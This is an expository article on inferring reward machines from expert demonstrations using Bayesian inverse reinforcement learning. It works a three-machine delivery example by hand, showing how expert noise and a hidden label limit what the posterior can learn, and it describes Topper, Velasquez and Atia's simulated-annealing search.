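# Inferring reward machines from expert demonstrations: posteriors, priors and what widens them

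## Reward machines, demonstrations and Bayes' rule

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that gives reward according to the history of events in an environment. It can express tasks whose steps must happen in order, such as "fetch coffee, then go to the office", where reaching the office earns a reward only after the coffee has been fetched. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues first proposed the idea in 2018 as a way for programmers to specify a task for a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to collect reward. Their 2020 paper, *Reward Machines*, gives the standard definitions.

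Inferring a reward machine from demonstrations goes in the opposite direction. The learner has a record of an expert's states and actions during a task, and tries to work out which machine the expert was collecting reward from. This is a branch of inverse reinforcement learning, the recovery of rewards from behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives two reasons for doing this. The reward may be interesting in itself, as when a poker program models its opponent. Or the learner may be an apprentice who will take over the expert's job, in which case the reward is more useful than a copy of the expert's moves because the apprentice can use it to make a new plan when the environment changes.

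Many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every action equally good. Ramachandran and Amir therefore put a probability on each candidate reward instead of looking for a single answer. We can do the same for reward machines once we have defined a few terms.

### States, event labels and machines

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, a probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for each such move, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that only the current state and action matter, however the agent got there. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total discounted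 reward an agent can expect if it takes $a$ now and acts perfectly ever after, and it satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\big].$$

Solving this equation for every state and action is a planning problem. It is routine when $S$ is small.

Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrate reward machines with an office laid out as a grid. The agent moves one cell at a time, picks up coffee at certain cells and delivers it at another. The state of the environment is just the cell where the agent stands. A coarser set of event labels describes high-level facts such as "coffee collected" or "at the office". Toro Icarte and colleagues use a labelling function $L$ that maps each step $(s,a,s')$ to the set of labels that hold there. Much of the work on inference uses a simpler $L(s)$ that attaches one label to each state.

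A reward machine consists of a finite set $U$ of machine states, a starting state $u_0$, a function $\delta_u(u,\ell)$ that gives the next machine state when the machine reads label $\ell$ in state $u$, and a function $\delta_r(u,\ell)$ that gives the reward. For "coffee, then office" three machine states are enough:

| Machine state now | Event label | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
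| No coffee yet | Coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Office, or nothing | No coffee yet | 0 |
| Has coffee | Office | Finished | 1 |
| Has coffee | Coffee, or nothing | Has coffee | 0 |

The published machine has one more rule, which sends it straight to a finished state with no reward if the agent steps on one of the office's fragile decorations.

Definitions vary a little from paper to paper, but the basic idea is the same. Toro Icarte and colleagues call the kind in the table a "simple" reward machine because it outputs a number. Their general kind outputs a reward function over environment steps, chosen according to the machine state. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) singles out an accepting and a rejecting state and attaches rewards to moves between machine states.

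A reward machine with a single state can express any ordinary Markov reward. Additional states let it express sequences, loops, conditions and prohibitions. It can distinguish only those histories that a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish, so it cannot express a reward that depends on an unbounded count of visits to some cell.

### The product process

When the agent steps into the office, its reward depends on whether it has coffee, which the cell alone doesn't determine. The reward is therefore non-Markovian relative to $S$, meaning that it depends on the history as well as on the current state and action.

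The remedy is to track the machine state alongside the cell. The product process is a Markov decision process whose states are pairs $(s,u)$, with transition probabilities

$$p'\big((s',u') \mid (s,u),a\big) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The environment's transitions may be random, but the machine's state updates deterministically in response to them. Entering the office from ("next to the office", "no coffee yet") gives a reward of 0, and entering it from ("next to the office", "has coffee") gives a reward of 1. Because these pairs are now different states, the reward depends only on the current state and the step taken from it. The reward is therefore Markovian again, and standard planning methods apply. The state space is larger, since a grid of 100 cells combined with the three-state machine gives up to 300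 pairs.

An agent that does well in the product process has a policy $\pi(a \mid s,u)$, so it can choose different actions in the same cell at different stages of the task. The learner sees this behavior in the demonstrations, which do not record $u$.

### Why a reward on states falls short

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that depends only on the environment state. Suppose a corridor has coffee at the west end and an office at the east end. An expert starts in the middle, walks west to collect the coffee, then walks east through the same cells to the office. Under a reward on cells, east and west can both be optimal in the same cell only if they tie. With such a reward, the learner would predict an expert who is indifferent between the two directions, so it could not predict that the expert walks west before collecting the coffee and east afterwards.

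Rewards on states have limits even when the task needs no memory. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered defining a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. For each definition, they proved that some environments contain tasks that no Markov reward captures. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable unless it takes the second action in both states. Three of the four deterministic policies are then acceptable. Any reward that makes all three optimal must make both actions optimal in each state, which makes the forbidden policy optimal too. Of the three definitions, an ordering of trajectories is closest to "coffee, then office", which is a preference over whole histories.

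Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020) also provide experimental evidence in *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They compared a learner that tracks an automaton with two baselines, one with no memory and one with a few added memory bits. On navigation tasks with complicated structure, such as long sequences of subgoals with repeats, their learner's policy was at least nine times as likely to complete the task as the baselines' policies. The automaton doesn't account for the whole gap, because their learner could also ask the demonstrator whether particular sequences of subgoals complete the task. Still, the failure of the memory bits suggests that memory helps only if it is the right kind.

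Reinforcement-learning practitioners often add the memory a task needs to the state by hand, for example as a flag for "has coffee". But as Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, this requires knowing the reward, which here is unknown. Adding the entire history would be safe, but the number of states would then grow exponentially with the length of the episode. A reward machine is a compromise between the two. Its memory is finite and usually tiny, and the learner has to infer what that memory should hold.

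### What the learner observes

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, without rewards. In the basic version, the learner is also given the environment's dynamics and the labelling function, so it can compute the sequence of event labels.

Learning a reward machine from demonstrations differs from the better-known problem of learning one from rewards, because the learner sees only the expert's behaviour. In *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021), an agent explores an environment that returns a reward at every step, and searches for a machine that fits the resulting traces. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends this kind of learning to rewards with a random component. Such an agent can enter the office without coffee and receive 0, then enter it with coffee and receive 1, and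 conclude directly that the reward depends on the past. Someone watching an expert has to infer this from the expert's choices. The expert went west first despite the cost, so something there was probably worth the detour.

Even when the rewards are observed, more than one reward machine can fit them. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues show three machines that give identical rewards but keep track of different things, in a small world where pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms. The ambiguity is worse when the rewards are not observed, because two machines can give very different rewards and lead to the same behaviour.

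Other settings fall between these two. Memarian and colleagues' yes-or-no queries reveal some information about reward, and some earlier methods assume that the learner can see the machine state. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) go furthest in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*. They remove the event labels too, and ask which trajectories would be enough to recover the machine.

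### The posterior

Let $R$ be a candidate machine, $P(R)$ its prior probability and $D$ the demonstrations. Let $\pi_R$ be the policy that a model expert would follow if $R$ were the true machine. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_t \pi_R(a_t \mid s_t, u_t),$$

where $u_t$ is the machine state that $R$ reaches after reading the event labels up to time $t$. With several demonstrations the product runs over all of them, and the machine starts from $u_0$ at the beginning of each. The formula leaves out the probabilities $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)$ of the environment's own moves. They are the same for every candidate and cancel. It also leaves out the normalising constant, which requires a sum over all candidates; most algorithms manage without it because they only compare candidates two at a time.

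Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, set out this posterior for reward machines in general. To score one candidate, a learner has to:

- build the product of the environment with the candidate machine;
- solve that product process for its action values;
- run the recorded labels through the candidate to find the machine state at each step;
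- look up how probable each recorded action was in its pair $(s_t,u_t)$, and multiply these probabilities together with the prior.

Because $u_t$ depends on $R$, each candidate interprets the same demonstration differently. In the corridor example, the expert's walk west belongs to the first stage of "coffee, then office" and the walk east belongs to the second, so every step is sensible. A one-state machine that rewards reaching the office has no stages, and under it each step west is a mistake. The first candidate therefore gives the recorded actions a much higher probability.

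Calculating optimal action values, the second item on the list, takes most of the computing time. Ramachandran and Amir described this calculation as computationally demanding even for ordinary rewards, and they reduced the work by having their sampler move between neighbouring reward functions and keep the current optimal policy. A small change in reward usually leaves that policy optimal, or nearly so, and a few steps are enough to update it. This shortcut is harder to use with reward machines. Changing one of the machine's reward values is still a small change in reward, but redirecting one of its transitions alters the dynamics of the product process, and the old solution may then be a poor starting point.

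### Two models of the expert

The inference depends heavily on $\pi_R$, the model of how an expert with machine $R$ would behave. Most of the literature uses one of two models, both of which allow for a good but imperfect expert.

Ramachandran and Amir's is the Boltzmann likelihood. Carried over to the product process, it reads

$$\pi_R(a \mid s,u) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,u,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,u,a')}}.$$

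The rationality coefficient $\beta$ ($\alpha$ in Ramachandran and Amir) sets how strongly the expert favours better actions. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the expert becomes optimal. Choices depend only on differences in value. If one action is better than another by $\Delta$, the expert is $e^{\beta\Delta}$ times as likely to choose it. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, and behaviour alone cannot separate the two. The model assumes that the expert is trying to maximise total reward, as opposed to exploring, and that the policy does not change over time. For a reward machine, the policy is a fixed function of the pair $(s,u)$, so the expert's action probabilities in a given environment state $s$ may change only when the machine state $u$ changes.

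The other model comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which describes each path by its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. Many probability distributions over paths would reproduce the average features of the demonstrations. The model uses the one with the highest entropy, which assumes nothing beyond those averages. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a whole path is then proportional to $e^{\text{total reward}}$.

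They compare the two models on a small road map with three equally good routes from A to B. At A the driver chooses between two roads. One is route 3, and the other later forks into routes 1 and 2. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann model gives the two roads at A equal probability because they are equally good, so route 3 gets 50%, while routes 1 and 2 get 25% each because they share the first road.

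Ziebart and colleagues tested this on more than 100,000 miles of driving by Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Maximum entropy's most likely route matched at least 90% of the real one in 53.0% of test trips, compared with 50.4% for the Boltzmann model. That gain was modest, but the gap in average log probability was more substantial (−6.85 against −7.91), and this measure matters more for Bayesian inference because the posterior is calculated from probabilities. However, a road network is close to deterministic, and the 2008 method handles randomness only approximately, by assuming it has little effect on behaviour.

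When chance does matter, plain maximum entropy has a more serious fault. It lets the predicted action depend on events that have not happened yet. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia give the example of a grid with a wind that sometimes blows the agent off course: the forecast discounts the chance of slipping, so it comes out too optimistic and does not expect the agent to correct its path after a slip. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, repaired this by conditioning each action only on the states and actions up to that moment. The resulting policy comes from the soft Bellman equations. For the product process and an episode of fixed length, they are

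$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,u,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\beta r + V^{\text{soft}}(s',u')\big],$$
$$V^{\text{soft}}(s,u) = \log \sum_a e^{Q^{\text{soft}}(s,u,a)},$$
$$\pi_R(a \mid s,u) = e^{\,Q^{\text{soft}}(s,u,a) - V^{\text{soft}}(s,u)}.$$

A computer solves these equations backwards from the last step. Replacing the log-sum-exp in the second line with a maximum turns them into ordinary value iteration, the textbook method for finding an optimal policy. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also proved that, among all forecasts that use only past information, this one has the smallest worst-case log-loss over the behaviours that share the observed averages.

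Both models make an action exponentially more likely as its value rises, but they define value differently. The Boltzmann expert may make a mistake now, although the value of each action assumes optimal choices from the next step onwards. Under maximum causal entropy, later choices are as noisy as the current one, and a state's value increases with the number of good continuations. In the road map, if each route has total reward $r$, the soft value at the fork is $\log(e^{\beta r} + e^{\beta r}) = \beta r + \log 2$, while the value of route 3 is $\beta r$. The expert is therefore twice as likely to take the forked road as the other, and each route has probability $1/3$.

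The $\log 2$ does not depend on $\beta$, so raising $\beta$ will not make the two models agree when routes tie, although they converge where one action is strictly better. The choice of expert model can therefore shift the posterior over reward machines, particularly between a task that can be done in many equally good ways and one that can be done in few.

### Posterior, MAP estimate or consistent set

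Methods that share this framework can return different kinds of answer. The most complete is the posterior itself, which gives a probability for every candidate. For ordinary rewards, Ramachandran and Amir showed how to summarise the posterior by its mean. A fixed policy's value is linear in the reward, so the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward also minimises the expected loss over the posterior. They recommended the mean over the MAP estimate, the single most probable candidate, because posteriors in inverse reinforcement learning tend to have several peaks and one peak represents the others poorly.

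Reward machines cannot be averaged this way. Topper and colleagues note that it is unclear what averaging two machines would mean. If one moves to a new machine state on "coffee" and the other stays put, there is no machine halfway between them. One can still average the return that a given plan would earn under each machine, but that gives a score for the plan, not a machine. Topper and colleagues instead use a MAP estimate, as do Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia for pass-or-fail tasks. Ramachandran and Amir's warning about peaks applies to both.

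Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, do not assign probabilities to machines. They assume that the learner knows the expert's exact action probabilities for every label history up to some length, and they use a logic solver to find a machine consistent with those probabilities. The target is the set of all machines that would produce this behaviour. Separating these machines from all others with certainty requires exact knowledge of the policy. With a finite number of demonstrations and a finite $\beta$, every action has positive probability under every candidate, so the data can make a machine very improbable but cannot rule it out.

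The consistent set is still useful to a Bayesian because it shows where the data cannot help. Some machines are policy-equivalent: they lead the modelled expert to behave identically in the given environment. Any demonstration is then equally likely under each of them, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays equal to the ratio of their prior probabilities. In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Murjani and Patel (2026) proved the corresponding result for a related class of models, in which the dynamics depend on history, and checked the proof by computer. They also warn that an estimator that returns one model gives no indication that others fit equally well.

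## A delivery task with three candidate machines, worked by hand

In a small enough task, the whole posterior can be worked out with a pocket calculator. The task below is a simplified version of the office grid of Toro Icarte and colleagues, with one decision per episode and three candidate machines. An unreliable expert and a missing event label both leave the learner uncertain here, but more demonstrations remove only the uncertainty caused by the unreliable expert.

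The expert starts each episode at a junction. The direct route to the office takes 2 steps. The detour takes 4 and passes through cell X, which holds coffee. There is no mail anywhere the expert can reach. The episode ends at the office, so an expert who arrives without coffee cannot go back for it. The discount factor is 0.9, and every machine pays 1 when its task is complete and 0 otherwise. The learner considers three machines and gives each a prior probability of 1/3:

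- A: "coffee, then office"
- B: "office"
- C: "mail, then office"

### From values to choice probabilities

A reward that arrives $n$ steps after the junction is worth $0.9^n$. (The Bellman equation given earlier leaves the first step undiscounted. Using it here would divide every value by 0.9, which has the same effect as raising $\beta$ from 10 to about 11.1.)

Under A, the detour moves the machine to "has coffee" at X and gives a reward of 1 at the office, so its discounted return is $0.9^4 = 0.6561$. The direct route ends the episode with the machine still in its first state, so its return is 0. Under B, both routes give the reward, but the direct route gives it sooner, so its return is $0.9^2 = 0.81$, compared with 0.6561 for the detour. Under C, there is no mail to collect, so the machine never leaves its first state and both routes have a return of 0.

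With two options, the Boltzmann likelihood depends only on the difference $\Delta$ between the value of the detour and the value of the direct route:

$$P(\text{detour}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}.$$

| Machine | Value of detour | Value of direct route | $\Delta$ | P(detour), $\beta = 10$ | P(detour), $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: coffee, then office | 0.656 | 0 | 0.656 | 0.999 | 0.658 |
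| B: office | 0.656 | 0.810 | −0.154 | 0.177 | 0.462 |
| C: mail, then office | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Maximum causal entropy would give the same probabilities, because the expert has no later choices to make.

### Five detours

Suppose the learner watches five episodes and the expert takes the detour every time. The likelihood of a machine is then its detour probability to the fifth power. This assumes that the expert's choices are independent of one another once the action values are fixed. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states this assumption explicitly.

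At $\beta = 10$ the three likelihoods are 0.9930, 0.0002 and 0.0313, which add up to 1.0244. The priors are equal, so dividing each likelihood by this total gives the posterior. At $\beta = 1$ the likelihoods are 0.1237, 0.0210 and 0.0313, and the calculation is the same.

| Machine | Prior | Posterior, $\beta = 10$ | Posterior, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: coffee, then office | 0.333 | 0.969 | 0.703 |
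| B: office | 0.333 | 0.0002 | 0.119 |
| C: mail, then office | 0.333 | 0.031 | 0.178 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.58 | 0.20 | 1.17 |

The last row is the Shannon entropy, $-\sum_R P(R)\log_2 P(R)$, which measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 when one machine has all the probability and $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ when all three are equally likely. Five detours remove most of the uncertainty if the expert is reliable and about a quarter of it if the expert is careless.

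B and C lose probability for different reasons. An expert who only wants to reach the office has no reason to walk two extra steps, so at $\beta = 10$ every detour counts heavily against B. If the route through X were as short as the other, B would still have a posterior of about 0.03 after five trips, because an expert with no interest in coffee would go that way half the time. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2015) uses the same distinction to study how people infer subgoals. Its 29 participants watched workers carry items through a warehouse, eight trips for each job, and judged which items the job required. Sometimes a worker made a detour to reach an item, which is good evidence that the worker needed it. Other times the item was on a shortest path anyway, so an observer could only judge whether the worker passed it too often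 for coincidence. The participants' judgments correlated at 0.973 with those of a Bayesian model that assumes a Boltzmann-like worker.

C's reward is out of reach, so here it amounts to the all-zero reward, which fits any behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if we assume only that the expert behaves optimally, no series of experiments can rule such a reward out. The Boltzmann likelihood does count against it, because it assumes that an indifferent expert picks each route with probability 1/2, independently each time, so five detours in a row have a probability of only 1/32. Independence is a substantial assumption, since an expert who didn't care which way to go but had a habit of walking past X would also make five detours.

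### What the expert's noise does

Five detours in a row are typical of a coffee-fetcher at $\beta = 10$. At $\beta = 1$ the same expert would take the detour on only about two trips in three, so five in a row would happen about one time in eight. The average evidence per episode is therefore a fairer measure of how much noise slows learning. If A is the true machine, each episode at $\beta = 10$ provides on average 0.98 bits of evidence for A over C (the expected base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio). At $\beta = 1$ it provides 0.074 bits. The learner can still become equally sure at $\beta = 1$, but it needs about thirteen times as many episodes.

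The learner also needs the right $\beta$. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) describe the trade-off for a model of how people infer each other's goals. A high $\beta$ fits efficient paths very well and noisy ones very poorly, while a low $\beta$ fits most paths moderately well and none closely. Suppose the fifth trip in our example had been direct. At $\beta = 10$, a coffee-fetcher makes that mistake about once in 700 episodes, so the posterior of A falls from 0.969 to 0.04, and that of C, which predicts no particular route, rises to 0.93. At $\beta = 1$, the same trip is unremarkable, and A remains the most probable machine at 0.54.

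If the learner does not know $\beta$, it can average over the possibilities. Let $\beta$ be 1 or 10 with equal probability, independently of the machine. The likelihood of A for the original five detours is then the mean of 0.9930 and 0.1237, which is 0.5583. For B the mean is 0.0106, and for C it is 0.0313 either way. The posterior of A comes out at 0.93, with an entropy of 0.42 bits. This is much closer to the result for $\beta = 10$ than to the one for $\beta = 1$, because five identical choices are themselves evidence of a consistent expert: they raise the probability that $\beta = 10$ from 0.50 to 0.85. (The two values of $\beta$ can be told apart only because the reward is fixed at 1.)

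### Hiding the label of X

So far the learner has known that X holds coffee. Suppose instead that X holds either coffee or mail, each with probability 1/2, and that the expert knows which but the learner does not. X holds the same item in every episode.

The learner has to average the likelihood of each machine over the two possible labels, a small instance of the general sum over labellings. If X holds coffee, A makes the detour worth 0.656 and C makes it worthless. If X holds mail, it is the other way round. At $\beta = 10$, five detours therefore have the likelihood

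$$\tfrac12(0.9930) + \tfrac12(0.0313) = 0.5121$$

under A, and exactly the same under C. B doesn't depend on the label and stays at 0.0002. The posterior is 0.4999 for A, 0.4999 for C and 0.0002 for B, with an entropy of 1.00 bit.

Observing more detours, or any mixture of detours and direct trips, would not help distinguish A from C. Swapping the words "coffee" and "mail" throughout the problem turns A into C and leaves the priors and the expert's movements unchanged. Every possible record of this expert is therefore equally likely under both machines. In the terms used earlier, A with coffee at X and C with mail at X are policy-equivalent.

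The learner has still learned something from the demonstrations. Before them, the four combinations of A or C with a label were equally likely. Afterwards, "A, and X holds coffee" and "C, and X holds mail" have a probability of 0.485 each, and the two mismatched combinations have 0.015 each. The learner is nearly certain that the expert wants whatever is at X, but can't tell whether that is coffee or mail.

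The table gives the entropy over the three machines after a run of nothing but detours.

| Detours observed | Label known, $\beta = 10$ | Label known, $\beta = 1$ | Label hidden, $\beta = 10$ | Label hidden, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

Both columns fall towards 0 when the label is known, though at different rates, and both level off at 1 bit when it is hidden. A single entropy figure can therefore mislead. After five detours, the careless expert with a known label leaves more uncertainty (1.17 bits) than the reliable expert with a hidden label (1.00 bit), but further observation will remove the uncertainty only in the first case.

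An exact tie needs equal priors. If the learner thinks X holds coffee with probability 0.8, then A has a posterior of 0.78 after five detours at $\beta = 10$, and it rises towards 0.80 without passing it. That ceiling comes entirely from the learner's prior about the label. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) derives a general result of this kind: in the limit, the data determine only a region of possible answers, and the prior determines how the probability is spread within it. A posterior of 0.80 looks the same whether it rests on the data or on the prior. One way to tell is to change the prior and see whether the posterior moves.

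### Which observations would break the tie

Statisticians often call uncertainty "epistemic" if more data would remove it and "aleatoric" if it comes from chance. The tie between A and C fits neither description, because the expert has one definite machine but more data of the same kind can't show which it is. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this division leaves out such cases and splits epistemic uncertainty into two kinds. Sample-reducible uncertainty shrinks with more data from the same source, while mechanism-reducible uncertainty shrinks only with data from a different source. In Young's example, a hidden bit has no effect on the training data but determines the answer to the learner's question. The uncertainty stays at one bit however large the training set grows, but a single observation from the right source removes it.

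In the delivery task, the simplest such observation is to look at X. If it holds coffee, the posterior of A returns to 0.969. If the learner cannot look at X, it can watch the same expert in a second building where it can read the labels. Suppose this building has two 4-step routes to the office, one past coffee and the other past mail. At $\beta = 10$, the expert takes the coffee route with probability 0.9986 under machine A and 0.0014 under machine C. Seeing one trip past the coffee multiplies the odds of A against C by about 707, which raises the posterior of A from 0.50 to 0.998 and lowers the entropy from 1.00 bit to 0.02.

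Not every second building would do so well, and the learner can compare them in advance. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects the environment with the highest expected information gain about the reward, which is the average drop in entropy that one more demonstration there would bring. It estimates this by drawing rewards from the current posterior and simulating a Boltzmann expert for each. With only A and C still in contention, we can calculate the gain exactly:

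| Where to watch the next trip ($\beta = 10$) | Expected gain about A against C (bits) |
|---|---|
| The same building, X unlabelled | 0 |
| The same layout, X known to hold coffee, no mail | 0.30 |
| Equal routes past labelled coffee and labelled mail | 0.98 |

The second option is weaker because an expert with machine C would be indifferent there and would walk past the coffee half the time.

Whether the gain matters depends on how the learner will use the machine. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes between learning the reward for its own sake and learning just enough to act well. An apprentice who will only work in the first building can copy the detour without learning what X holds. The tie matters once the apprentice moves to a building where coffee and mail are kept in separate places.

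Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity "experimental unidentifiability", which they distinguish from differences in the reward's units or baseline. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a cell x, and that path passes through a cell y. The agent may be rewarded only at x, or it may also receive a smaller reward at y. Observing the agent in a second maze with different walls separates the two explanations. In simulations on 10-by-10 mazes with rewards of up to 10, even the best learner confined to a single maze misjudged some cell's reward by more than 5 on average. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that, for ordinary rewards, observing the policies of experts with the same reward in two environments with different transitions or discount factors is typically enough to identify that reward up to a constant.

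A second environment can separate A from C only if "coffee" and "mail" differ in it in a way the learner can see. Shortening the direct route or changing the discount factor would alter the expert's detour probabilities, but A and C would remain tied because swapping "coffee" and "mail" would still have no visible effect.

Occasional informative episodes also resolve the uncertainty only slowly. Young considers a learner that gets a small fraction $\eta$ of its ordinary data from the informative source. The uncertainty eventually disappears, but the number of samples needed grows in proportion to $1/\eta$. If one delivery in a thousand took place in the labelled building, a learner with a few dozen demonstrations would probably still be unable to break the tie.

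Noise also slows the learner in the second building. At $\beta = 1$, one trip past the coffee multiplies the odds of A by only 1.93, so the learner must see ten more coffee trips than mail trips to match the evidence from a single coffee trip at $\beta = 10$. An expert with machine A would need about 32 trips, on average, to reach that lead.

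## Searching all reward machines of a given size: Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024)

Topper and colleagues' learner scores every reward machine with a given number of states, whereas the delivery task had a shortlist of three. Each score combines a Boltzmann likelihood with a prior that favours simple machines. This is the most direct use of the posterior set out earlier, and the main difficulty is the number of candidates.

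### Counting the machines

A machine with $n$ states that reads $m$ labels amounts to two tables, one of next machine states and one of rewards, each with $n$ rows and $m$ columns. The rewards come from a finite set of $G$ values, which the learner knows in advance. There are therefore

$$(nG)^{nm}$$

possible machines. With two states, two labels ("coffee" and "office") and rewards of 0 or 1, that makes $4^4 = 256$.

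Topper and colleagues discard any machine that has a state no sequence of labels can reach or that never gives a reward. In the small case, the second state is reachable if at least one label moves the machine out of its starting state, which happens in 12 of the 16 transition tables. Only one of the 16 reward tables is all zeros, so $12 \times 15 = 180$ machines remain.

The reachability rule is meant to stop the same task from appearing at several sizes, but it doesn't catch every repeat. If the two rows of the reward table are identical, the reward never depends on the machine state, so one state would be enough. Of the 180 machines, 36 have identical rows. They express only three tasks (reward coffee, reward the office, or reward both), each with 12 different transition tables, so the 180 machines represent 147 tasks. The repeats don't matter when the goal is to find the single best machine,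 but computing the probability of a task requires summing the probabilities of all the machines that express it.

The office grid has four labels, counting a plain cell as one: coffee, office, decoration and nothing. A three-state machine with rewards of 0 or 1 has $6^{12}$ possible forms, or about 2.2 billion, and scoring each one would require solving a planning problem.

### Why each action carries its history

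In ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the demonstration is a set of state-action pairs whose order doesn't matter. Here the learner also needs the machine state at each action, but the demonstration can't include it because each candidate machine has its own states. Topper and colleagues therefore record triples $(s_i, \lambda_i, a_i)$, where $\lambda_i$ is the whole sequence of labels up to action $a_i$. The learner can use $\lambda_i$ to compute the machine state $u_i$ under any candidate.

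### A prior that favours doing nothing

At first Topper and colleagues gave every machine the same prior probability. They found it more useful to favour machines in which most labels have no effect. In their prior, each entry of the reward table is zero with probability $p_r$, and each entry of the transition table leaves the machine in its current state with probability $p_t$. The remaining probability is split equally among the other rewards or states. If a machine has $i$ zero-reward entries and $j$ self-transitions, then

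$$P(R) \;\propto\; p_r^{\,i}\left(\frac{1-p_r}{G-1}\right)^{nm-i} p_t^{\,j}\left(\frac{1-p_t}{n-1}\right)^{nm-j}.$$

They use $p_r = 3/4$ and $p_t = 3/5$ throughout.

Suppose one transition in "coffee, then office" is changed so that picking up a second coffee moves the machine from "has coffee" back to "no coffee yet". The original machine has a self-transition there, with probability $3/5$, while the altered machine moves to one particular other state, with probability $(2/5)/2 = 1/5$. All the other factors cancel, so the prior ratio is 3 to 1 in favour of the simpler, original machine. With two reward values, changing a zero reward to a 1 also divides the prior by $(3/4)/(1/4) = 3$. In a machine with four states and three reward values, the two factors are 4.5 and 6.

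These preferences are mild. The true machine for the office grid, including the rule about decorations, has four transitions that change its state and one non-zero reward, out of 12 entries in each table. Tables drawn at random from the prior (before discarding invalid ones) average 4.8 such transitions and 3 non-zero rewards. The prior therefore suits this task fairly well, and if anything favors slightly more complicated machines.

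### The search, step by step

Simulated annealing is a random search that often accepts worse candidates at the beginning and seldom does so near the end. A "temperature" $T$ controls how often. With $P(D \mid R)$ for the likelihood of the demonstrations, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw a valid machine at random and solve its product process by policy iteration, a standard planning method.
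2. Propose a neighbour. Each entry of both tables changes to a new random value with probability $p$, and at least one entry must change. If the result is invalid, draw again.
3. Solve the neighbour's product process and calculate its likelihood.
4. Move from the current machine $R_1$ to the neighbour $R_2$ with probability
$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{P(D \mid R_2)}{P(D \mid R_1)}\right)^{1/T}\frac{P(R_2)}{P(R_1)}\right).$$
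5. Keep a record of the machine with the highest score so far, where the score is $P(D \mid R)^{1/T_{\min}}\,P(R)$ and $T_{\min}$ is the lowest temperature in the schedule.
6. Every few steps, multiply $T$ and $p$ by constants slightly below 1, until each reaches its minimum.

(The score in step 5 follows the paper's pseudocode. The main text prints the posterior where the likelihood should be, which would count the prior more than once.)

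Topper and colleagues adopted step 2 after they tried changing one entry at a time and the search got stuck. This could happen, for example, when the search has to get from "office" to "coffee, then office". It must stop rewarding an office visit without coffee and start rewarding one with coffee, and a machine with only one of these changes may explain the expert's behavior worse than the "office" machine does. In the office grid, the two tables have 24 entries in total, so a proposal changes about 12 entries when $p = 1/2$ and about 2 when $p$ reaches its minimum of $1/12$.

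The temperature lets the search cross bad regions. Suppose a neighbour's log-likelihood is 1,000 lower than the current machine's and the priors are equal. At $T = 1$, the search would effectively never accept the neighbour. At $T = 100{,}000$, the starting temperature in the office grid, it accepts with probability 0.99. At the minimum temperature of 300, the probability is 0.04.

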